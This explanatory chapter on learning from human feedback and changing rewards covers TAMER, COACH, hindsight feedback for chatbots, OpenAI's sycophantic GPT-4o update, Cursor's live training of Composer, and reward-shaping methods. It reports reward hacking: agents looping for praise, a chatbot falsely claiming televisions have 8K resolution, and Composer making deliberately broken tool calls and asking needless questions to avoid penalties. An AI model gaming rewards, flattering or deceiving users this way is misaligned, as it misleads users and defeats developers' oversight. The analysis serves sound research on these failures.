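People can supply step rewards by watching an agent and praising or scolding what it does. This takes no programming, and it works even if the trainer couldn't write the goal as a formula. But people's reactions depend on what they expected, what they noticed and what they are trying to communicate, so an agent that treats praise as a quantity to maximize can learn something its trainer never wanted.

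### Predicting the trainer's reaction

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER for trainers who press one key to approve and another to disapprove. From these key presses the agent learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$, which predicts the trainer's reaction to action $a$ in state $s$. It then takes the action with the best predicted reaction:

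$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

The agent ignores all later reactions, as if its discount factor were 0. Knox and Stone argue that it can do this because the trainer has already considered each action's later effects. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly can criticize the move immediately, even though the harm may not appear until many pieces later. The agent only has to work out which of its last few actions the trainer was reacting to.

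Matching a reaction to the action that caused it is easy in Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece per second. In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than a person can respond, so TAMER divided the credit for each reaction among recent actions. It treated all reaction delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. When the trainer presses nothing, the agent learns nothing, because the trainer may just have stopped paying attention.

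Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of each group could not program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while the published methods that Knox and Stone list for comparison cleared 5 or fewer. The best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The trainers' reactions helped the agents learn very quickly at first, but the agents could learn only as much as their trainers knew about good moves.

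### When praise adds up

TAMER ignores future reward, which looks like a weakness because most reinforcement learning uses a discount factor of 0.9 or more. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) tested what happens when agents trained by people take future reward into account. They first looked at how 46 people had trained earlier Tetris and Mountain Car agents. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the trainers of eight Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines per game had given mostly positive reward.

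When people's reactions are mostly positive, an agent that maximizes their sum can get more reward by going in circles than by finishing the task, as happened with the agent that got a point for every step forward. Knox and Stone used models of how 19 trainers reacted in Mountain Car, and had new agents maximize the rewards the models predicted. With no discount, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. The agents generally collected more predicted reward as they got worse at the task.

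Those trainers had been reacting to agents that ignored the future, and they might have behaved differently with agents that took it into account. In a second experiment, Knox and Stone therefore had people teach agents to cross a grid, with each agent using the discount factor being tested. Each group had only seven to ten usable trainers, but success clearly fell as the discount factor rose, and 86.6% of trainers created loops that earned positive reward. Some trainers adapted, and at discount factors of 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

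Changing the task helped more than changing the trainers. In a continuing version, the program moved the agent from the goal back to the start, which counted as one more move for the agent. Reaching the goal then no longer ended the praise. Suppose each step forward earns 1 and each step back earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking to the goal over and over earns 100 in total, while repeatedly stepping forward and back earns about 50.

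In this version, agents generally did well at any discount factor below 1. Those that looked far ahead also seemed to learn where the goal was, not only which way to move in each cell, which helps if something blocks the usual route. But the grid had only 30 cells, and the agents could update their estimates for all of them about 40 times per move. When agents mainly updated the cells near their current position, as they would have to in a large task, positive rewards caused problems again.

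### Praise as a comparison

TAMER assumes that an action in a given state deserves the same reaction whenever it occurs. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people react that way by asking them to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain cells. The dog actually followed a script. For two rounds it walked through the forbidden cells, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round it took the detour, whatever it had done before. The table shows how people reacted to its first step in that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

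| What the dog had done before | Mean reaction | Median reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through forbidden cells | +9.8 | +24 |
| Taken the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise an agent when its action improved on its usual behavior and to scold it otherwise. The advantage behaves the same way because it compares an action's value with the policy's average. Suppose three actions have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The middle action has an advantage of about +0.3 when the agent almost always takes the worst one, but about −0.4 once the agent has learned to take the best one.

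MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans), therefore puts the person's feedback $f$ where a policy-gradient algorithm would put the advantage:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The method needs no critic because a person evaluates the actions instead. If the person's feedback equals the advantage, the policy improves until no small change would make it better.

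A test on a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot, shows how COACH and TAMER differ. Using TAMER, the trainer gave rapid series of rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball and move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove off. This happened because TAMER treats each reaction as a measurement of how good the action is. If the robot's estimates were 10 for staying and 5 for moving, a reward of 1 would lower the estimate for staying, and the robot would move once that estimate fell below 5. In COACH, any positive reward makes the action more likely.

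The robot learned five behaviors with COACH, each in less than two minutes, but only three of them with TAMER. TAMER failed on the two behaviors that the trainer built up from simpler parts. To teach one of these, driving to the cylinder, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a strong reward that COACH spread over the whole approach. One of the researchers, a skilled trainer, did all the training, so the test doesn't show how well COACH works for most people.

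*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can learn poor behavior even from advantage feedback. It also proves that an episodic variant converges whether people's feedback is an advantage, an ordinary reward or a comment on the desired policy.

### What people mean by a reward

A trainer can use praise as an incentive to repeat an action or as a message that the action was right. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used loops, sequences of actions that bring the learner back to where it started, to distinguish the two uses. A trainer who uses praise as an incentive should avoid giving net reward for a loop, since the learner could repeat it to collect more, but a trainer who uses praise as a message has no reason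 to avoid this.

In their first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single moves, each by a different virtual dog, on a small grid with a path to a house and a garden the dogs were meant to avoid. The scale ran from −1 for an electric shock, through scolding and praise, to +1 for treats. Participants also said which sequences of feedback a dog would like overall, such as two scoldings followed by three praises. Based on those answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that made at least one loop worth repeating for a dog. One six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned an average total of 1.20.

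These participants' feedback averaged −0.03 over all moves, so a general habit of praising too much can't explain the loops. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could get praise by pacing back and forth. Turning the task into a continuing one would do little to prevent this, because pacing would bring as much reward as walking to the house.

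People might still remove the loops once they see a dog improve. When Ho and colleagues showed people a single dog that got better over several simulated days, they gave smaller rewards over time for the steps on the way to the house. By day 12, after seven days of perfect behavior, these rewards still averaged about 0.43, although the six-step loop no longer earned clearly more than zero. This only partly supports COACH, because an action that the dog always takes has an advantage of 0, and people's rewards fell towards that value but stayed too high. In further experiments, people trained actual learning programs, including some that exploited loops. Across all the experiments, Ho and colleagues found a strong bias towards using rewards to communicate.

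An agent could read praise as a message by inferring which policy the trainer has in mind. If $h$ is the history of states $s_i$, actions $a_i$ and feedback $f_i$, the probability that the trainer wants the policy $\pi^*$ is

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Suppose two routes seem equally likely to be the one the trainer wants, and the trainer praises a move with probability 0.9 if it belongs to that route and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the trainer praises a move that belongs only to the left route, the probability that the trainer wants the left route rises to 82%, and praise for a second such move raises it to 95%. Further praise makes the agent more certain, but never gives it a reason to go back for more praise.

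### Approval before the consequences

Chatbots are usually trained to maximize people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this goes wrong when the value of an answer depends on what the user does next. Someone who rates advice as soon as they get it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences that guess.

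Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of those on offer has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one model has 8K and the shopper is 95% convinced, the shopper expects the purchase to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but it is actually worth −1. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0. The false claim therefore gets a higher rating than the honest answer if the shopper rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, but a lower one if the shopper does so after delivery.

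In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a small language model, Llama-2-7b, acted as the shop's chatbot and could see the price and eight features of each of three products. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who couldn't see the features. It asked the chatbot questions, then bought one product or none. It also provided the training feedback by comparing pairs of conversations. In one version it compared them immediately. In the other, which the researchers call hindsight, a simulation first told it whether its purchase had met its requirement.

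They measured true utility much as in the television example, except that a suitable purchase scored less than 1 if a cheaper suitable product was available. Both utility and satisfaction ranged from −1 to 1.

| Feedback during training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions did.

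The researchers then tested similar models on 200 people, 100 per model. Each person received a requirement, chose questions to ask the chatbot and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot before and again after buyers learned whether the product was suitable.

| Feedback during training | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | True utility | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
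| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study is simpler than real shopping, because each participant had an assigned requirement that the product either met or didn't, and saw answers the models had written in advance.

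The two kinds of feedback differ in what the evaluator knows and when they give the rating. Asking the shopper a day later wouldn't help if they hadn't yet unboxed the television. Simulation avoids the wait but introduces its own errors. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot's answer can't influence these errors, so they do less harm than a customer's mistaken guesses. When they used the chatbot's own, weaker model for the simulation, utility was still positive, at 0.12. However, a consistently wrong simulator, for example one that treated every cheap television as a disappointment, would train the chatbot to give bad advice.

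OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter people, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

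Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

### A new model every five hours

Cursor went further in using live reactions as a reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how the company trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses to its work, which software in the editor records. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and replaces the old version if there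 are no significant regressions.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day and keep the training data close to the current policy. Jackson and colleagues expect that using data from older versions would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

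Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users at the same time. For Composer 1.5, it reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

The gains are small, and Cursor gives no starting levels or margins of error, though a few percent can still matter for a tool this heavily used. Cursor measured edits that stay in the code and messages without complaints, which are close to the user responses that the training rewards. The gains show that the training produced more of the responses it was designed to produce, but they are weaker evidence that the code got better.

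### Broken calls and unnecessary questions

Composer exploited this system in at least two ways. To read a file or run a command, it has to make a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of solving a task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while training doesn't score a broken call. Broken calls became more likely, probably because training lowered the probability of other responses to hard tasks whenever they failed, and the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

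The other exploit was harder to recognize, because asking a clarifying question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question when an edit was risky. Because of a quirk in the reward, there was no point at which asking another question became worse than making an edit. The share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Li and Shi's agents had avoided penalties more crudely, by doing nothing.

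### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every stage from data collection to the reward formula may contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users trying to get work done will object, whereas in a simulation a cheating model just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", a higher reward means a better model by definition.

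That last point assumes what a developer needs to find out. Cursor's reward did not capture what users wanted in either case, and Cursor does not say that complaints exposed the problem. Users who saw a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor threw those examples away, so their annoyance could not reduce the model's reward. Cursor saw the other problem in its own statistics on how often Composer edited code.

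Users also can't object to something they haven't noticed. People in Liang and colleagues' study gave almost the same first rating to a misleading chatbot and a more honest one, and users who tried OpenAI's flattering update seemed to like it. A coding agent could please its users with code that runs but has a security flaw or will be hard to change later.

The contrast with simulation is also overstated. Developers can check a simulated agent against a measure that it doesn't train on. Accuracy tests, for example, exposed the agents that exploited process reward models.

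Still, Cursor's argument fits programming better than shopping advice or conversation. Users can run the code, see an error and undo an edit, often within minutes, so their reactions reflect some of the consequences. A new version every five hours also gives the company many chances to notice a sudden change and reverse it. Real users probably make cheating harder when it quickly inconveniences them and the training system counts their response, but Cursor's evidence doesn't cover exploits that users like or can't see.

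### When feedback arrives hours later

At the time of the post, most sessions were short and Composer got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, returning to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer, but they think it would also be clearer, because the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

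A five-hour cycle is harder to maintain when feedback comes less often. Suppose Cursor collects data on one version for four hours. If users respond after three hours instead of one, it gets feedback only on work started in the first hour instead of the first three, a third as much. The company can then train on smaller and noisier batches, wait longer between versions, or use feedback on versions it has replaced, which brings back the problems of old data.

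A reward for hours of work also covers many more actions, so the agent faces the credit assignment problem that TAMER avoided by relying on an attentive trainer. Some exploits, such as asking questions to put off an edit, become less rewarding because the user can see that the work isn't done. Others may become more rewarding, because a reward for the finished result also reinforces earlier actions that made the result look better than it was. Some researchers therefore propose myopic optimization as a safety measure, reinforcing each action only for its own immediate reward.

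Later feedback is more accurate only if the user has learned more by then. A programmer who runs the finished program for a day learns things that nobody could have known from the first edit. But a programmer who comes back to thousands of new lines and approves them after a quick look may know less about each edit than someone who watched the agent make them one at a time.

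## What happens when the reward changes while the agent is learning?

Designers change a reward during training for three main reasons. They may want to fade out guidance the agent no longer needs, as with the decaying weight in the video-editing study. They may have to retrain a scorer because the policy now behaves in ways the scorer's training data didn't cover. Or they may have found a mistake in the reward, as Cursor did when its agent learned to put off edits by asking questions.

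Fading and retraining should not change the goal, so a guarantee that the best policy stays the same is useful for both. Correcting a mistake in the reward is meant to change the best policy, so the same guarantee would prevent the correction.

### A potential that changes over time

The 1999 shaping theorem assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended it to a potential $\Phi_t$ that can be different at every moment $t$, with the extra reward

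$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$$

The agent earns $\gamma^t\Phi_t(s_t)$, after discounting, for arriving in the state $s_t$ and pays back the same amount for leaving it. The sum over a rollout therefore still telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^N\Phi_N(s_N) - \Phi_0(s_0)$$

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that when the potential changes during learning, the best policies stay the same under essentially the same conditions as with a fixed potential.

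The reward added when the agent enters a state and the amount subtracted when it leaves must be based on the same value of the state's potential. Suppose there is no discount and the potential falls from 5 to 3 while the agent is in the state. If the program looks up the potential again when the agent leaves, the agent gains 5 on entering, loses 3 on leaving and ends up with 2 extra. A potential based on novelty falls with every visit, so it would then reward the agent for visiting.

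The same mistake can happen when a designer fades out guidance. Suppose the weight on a potential-based reward drops from 1 to 0.5 in the middle of a rollout. An agent that moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 before the drop, and back again after it, gains 10 and loses 5. Bahrpeyma shows that putting the weight inside the potential avoids this:

$$F_t = \gamma\,w_{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - w_t\Phi(s_t)$$

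Both moves now use the same weight for the state with potential 10, so the round trip earns nothing. If the weight changes only between rollouts, the original theorem already covers each rollout.

Another problem is that many algorithms learn repeatedly from stored experience, whose rewards were computed from old potentials. Bahrpeyma points out that updating only the arrival term breaks the cancellation. Updating both terms restores the 1999 formula, but each new potential also changes the correct value estimates.

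Suppose two actions in a state end the rollout with rewards of 4 and 3. If the state's potential rises from 0 to 5, their correct values fall to −1 and −2. When the agent next tries the better action, with a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for that action drops from 4 to 1.5, while its estimate for the other stays at 3. The agent now prefers the worse action until it corrects that estimate too. The theorem doesn't rule out such temporary errors, and Bahrpeyma considers it an open question how fast a reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

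### Advice disguised as a potential

People often find it easier to reward good moves than to assign a potential to every state. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a method that turns any such advice into a changing potential, supposedly without affecting the best policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a flaw in the argument that the best policy is unaffected.

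If $R^{\text{adv}}(s,a)$ is the reward the adviser gives, the method learns a potential for each action in each state by temporal differences, with the sign of the advice reversed:

$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow \Phi(s,a) + \beta\big[-R^{\text{adv}}(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)\big]$$

Once the estimates settle, the term in brackets averages 0, so the difference of potentials $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ averages $R^{\text{adv}}(s,a)$. The agent receives this difference as its extra reward, so on average that reward equals the original advice.

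This seems too good to be true, since the same procedure would accept the reward that sent the simulated bicycle round in circles. The problem is that the potential depends on the action. Shaping changes the values to

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi_t(s,a)$$

and the amount subtracted is no longer the same for all actions in a state. To recover the correct ranking, the agent has to add $\Phi_t(s,a)$ back before it chooses. Harutyunyan and colleagues thought that it had to add back the initial potential $\Phi_0(s,a)$, which they set to 0, so they left the correction out. Behboudian and colleagues show that $\Phi_0$ is correct only for the agent's very first action.

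Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.8, and advice in favor of the second has given it a potential of −0.5, while the first has a potential of 0. Their shaped values are 1.0 and 1.3, so the agent picks the worse action.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a four-cell grid, with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never learned the best route, even with more exploration. Adding back the current potential fixed this, but when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without advice. When the advice is always positive, the potentials keep getting more negative, so the correction subtracts more than the earlier rewards added.

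Their remedy leaves the reward alone. The agent learns $Q$ from the task reward and $\Phi$ from the advice, and picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the advice has no influence. This agent found the best route despite bad advice, and good advice helped it learn faster on a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. However, the researchers tuned the speed of the decay to the quality of the advice, using 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good on the small grid. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good has to guess how fast the decay should be, and a slow decay can waste a lot of training on bad advice.

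### Letting results set the weight

The agent's results can show whether the guidance is any good. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply a given shaping reward $f$ by a learned weight $z$, so that the agent trains on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

Training has two levels. The inner level improves the policy on $\tilde r$, and the outer level adjusts the weights' parameters $\phi$ so that the resulting policy earns more of the true reward $r$.

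Training a new policy for every change in the weights would take far too much computation, so one of their methods looks at the effect of a single policy update. With one weight $z$ for all states, the calculation is short. Let $g_r$ and $g_f$ be the policy gradients for the true reward and the shaping reward. The updated policy has the parameters $\theta' = \theta + \alpha(g_r + z\,g_f)$, and its true return $J$ changes with the weight as

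$$\frac{dJ(\theta')}{dz} = \alpha\,\nabla J(\theta')\cdot g_f$$

The weight therefore rises if the shaping reward pushes the policy in a direction that increases the true return. For example, if $g_f$ is (1, 3) and $\nabla J$ is (2, −1), their dot product is −1 and the weight falls.

Hu and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole for up to 200 steps, where the only true reward was a penalty when the pole fell. With a bonus of 0.1 for pushing the right way, two-level training did not clearly improve on adding the bonus directly. They then replaced the bonus with a penalty for reducing the pole's tilt. Agents that added this penalty to the reward unchanged did badly throughout training, and so did agents using Harutyunyan and colleagues' method. The two versions that followed the effect of policy updates reached about 180 steps, close to what an agent without shaping achieves. They had learned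 negative weights, which turned the penalty into a reward for good pushes.

In another test, a simulated one-legged robot got a bonus for using little force. It used less force at first, then more again as training reduced the bonus's influence. Learning was faster with a single weight for the bonus than with separate weights for each state when the bonus was consistently good or consistently bad. Separate weights helped when the bonus was good on one side of the balance point and bad on the other.

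This approach works only if the agent sometimes earns the true reward, because if every rollout fails, the true return doesn't show how to adjust the weights. It also lacks the 1999 guarantee that shaping preserves the best policies. None of the methods Bahrpeyma compares both selects its shaping reward by measured return and exactly preserves the best policies. A method could do both by having an outer level choose among potentials, since all of them preserve the best policies.

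### Step rewards from outcome labels

Language-model training can get step rewards from outcome labels alone by comparing the probabilities of two models. The derivation starts with a reward $R(\tau)$ for whole rollouts. If a policy maximizes this reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

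where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward, and writing the probability of a rollout as the product of the probabilities of its steps, gives

$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \beta\log Z$$

This is exact if the agent's actions fully determine what happens next, as they do when a model writes a proof. Each term in the sum can serve as an *implicit step reward*.

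Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so a second language model $\pi_\phi$ takes its place. Training adjusts this model so that its step rewards add up to a high total for successful rollouts and a low total for failed ones. On-policy distillation uses the same log-ratio, but its teacher is an existing model rather than one trained on these outcomes.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to take either of two first steps, and 80% of rollouts succeed after one and 20% after the other. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 1 for success, $\pi^*$ gives the two steps probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36. Their implicit rewards are $\log(0.64/0.5) = 0.25$ and $\log(0.36/0.5) = -0.33$.

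In this ideal case, each step's reward is the change in a potential. Crediting each step with all later rewards as well would therefore add only a baseline, as with Setlur and colleagues' progress scores.

PRIME (Cui and colleagues, 2025) computes an implicit reward for every token. It retrains $\pi_\phi$ together with the policy, using only labels for success and failure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* that scores for single tokens are too noisy for agents with many turns. Their method, iStar, instead gives one score to each turn, including the reasoning before the action.

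In each round of training, the agent makes eight attempts at a task, and an outcome check divides them into good and bad ones. Training then updates $\pi_\phi$ on pairs of a good rollout $\tau^+$ and a bad one $\tau^-$ by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t r_\phi(\tau^+,t) - \sum_t r_\phi(\tau^-,t)\Big), \qquad r_\phi(\tau,t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

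Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The constant $\beta\log Z$ drops out because both rollouts start from the same task. The reference $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the latest version of the policy, so the scorer and its reference both change as the agent learns. The policy's update adds the normalized step reward to the usual outcome advantage, each with a weight of 1.

### What iStar achieved

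Liu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on WebShop, a set of shopping tasks, and VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which some wrong pushes can't be undone. They combined iStar with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that uses the average reward of the other rollouts as each rollout's baseline. The table shows the average of the best success rates from three runs.

| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
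|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards, RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| Outcome rewards, GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

iStar's gain on the puzzle is clear, but its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between runs. The table reports each run's best score, so it would not show a later collapse. However, the training curves show iStar improving steadily, while PRIME stagnates and fluctuates sharply.

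iStar also works where success is a matter of opinion. In SOTOPIA, two language models play out social situations, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well each achieved its private goal. In the difficult situations, iStar raised a Llama model's rating from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper calls these gains 14% and 48%, but they are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

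In single-run tests on WebShop, iStar reached 89.1%, a version that scored every token reached 82.0%, and a version that combined step rewards with the outcome reward before normalization reached 81.3%. Some of iStar's lead is probably luck, since it averaged 86.5% over three runs. None of these tests kept the scorer fixed, so they don't show how much retraining it contributed.

The method needs no extra rollouts, and iStar reached RLOO's final WebShop score in about half as many updates. Liu and colleagues report that it generally did better for the same number of GPU hours, even though it has to train a second language model. But the method can't help an agent that always fails, because such an agent produces no good rollouts to put in the pairs.

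### Robots that cannot go back

Counting successful continuations requires returning to the same state many times, which a robot in a real kitchen can't do. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, instead compare what the robot did in successful and unsuccessful attempts. At step $h$ the reward is

$$r_h(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+_h(s,a)}{w^-_h(s,a)}\right)$$

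where $w^+_h$ and $w^-_h$ are the shares of successful and failed attempts in which the robot took action $a$ in state $s$ at that step. The clipping keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$.

A camera image almost never repeats exactly, so the researchers train a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones. If they train it on equal numbers of examples from each and it gives a probability $f$ of success, then $f/(1-f)$ estimates the ratio. Suppose a movement occurs in 40% of successes and 10% of failures. The classifier should give 0.8, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. With the weight of 0.05 that the researchers used in simulation, the movement earns about 0.07.

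The program adds each attempt's recording to the successes or the failures and regularly retrains the classifier, which changes the reward. Tsao and colleagues prove that in an environment without randomness, any policy that maximizes this reward still maximizes success. A robot that can no longer succeed is in a state that no successful attempt contains, so it earns the lowest possible bonus, $-\lambda\beta$, at every remaining step. A robot that succeeds earns at least as much in bonuses, plus 1 for succeeding. The proof holds for any collection of past attempts, so retraining never changes which policies are best.

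The proof fails when outcomes are random, because an action that succeeded once by luck may lead to failure most of the time. It also applies to exact counts, not a classifier's estimates. The method still worked on a real robot arm. Starting from a policy trained on recorded demonstrations, the arm learned to put corn in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, each with over 80% success. With outcome rewards alone, it failed to improve on the first two tasks. In simulation, a 3.3-billion-parameter robot model reached 90% success on four tasks in about half as many steps as it needed with outcome rewards.

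Tsao and colleagues also tested whether the scorer needs to keep learning about success. In simulated kitchens, a version that took its examples of success only from the robot's first 20 attempts did worse than one that kept adding new examples. This is expected for tasks where the robot started with a 2% success rate, because it then has a 67% chance of failing all 20 attempts. When the researchers supplied 200 successful demonstrations on two simpler tasks, a method with fixed examples did just as well. Updating the scorer seems to matter most when the early examples are few or unrepresentative.

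### Reward functions written by language models

A language model can also rewrite the whole reward function. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues released in 2023, has a language model write candidate reward functions as code, trains agents with them, and selects rewards by how well the agents do the task. Text2Reward, from the same year, also writes rewards as programs and revises them in response to evaluations. This is another two-level search, but the changes to the reward come from a language model instead of a gradient.

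Rewriting the reward only between runs keeps it fixed while each agent learns. This requires many training runs, and the search can select a reward function that did well by chance. If ten reward functions are equally good and chance makes the results vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 4.6 points better than average. Training again with new random seeds would expose this. A flaw in the task measure is harder to catch, because the search will favor rewards that lead agents to exploit it.

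Bahrpeyma classifies Eureka and Text2Reward as replacing the reward rather than shaping it. The original reward is no longer part of what the agent maximizes, so neither method guarantees that the best policy stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) instead uses a model that understands images and text to guide the choice of a potential, which keeps improving throughout training. By Devlin and Kudenko's theorem, the model's errors can slow learning but can't change the best policy. This guarantee still depends on the implementation. Bahrpeyma describes a system of this kind that recomputes stored rewards from its latest potential, and lists its guarantee as claimed rather than verified.

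### Keeping up without drifting

Retraining lets a scorer keep up with the policy, but the scorer then learns from behavior that its own scores helped produce. iStar and success visitation matching counter this by labeling new rollouts according to whether they succeed at the task. If the policy learns to get high scores without succeeding, those rollouts count as failures in the next round of training, and their steps lose reward. This protection depends on how accurate the outcome check is. A checker that accepts answers full of repeated text, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, would train the scorer to reward repetition.

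The scorer's training data also matters. iStar trains its scorer on the current policy's rollouts, which keeps the scores relevant. But once the agent stops taking a bad action, the rollouts no longer include examples of it, and the scorer could stop giving it a low score. Success visitation matching keeps all earlier attempts, and *DeepSeekMath* kept some older data too. Older data should make this problem less likely, but it also makes the scorer slower to adjust.

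A changing scorer also makes training harder to monitor, because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing later in training. In iStar, the implicit reward rose early in training and success rose afterwards, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the agent learning good local moves first. But as in on-policy distillation, the average log-ratio also rises towards 0 as the two models become more alike, which could explain part of the increase. To distinguish between these explanations, developers need a fixed measure of success that neither model trains on.

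### After a wrong reward has been corrected

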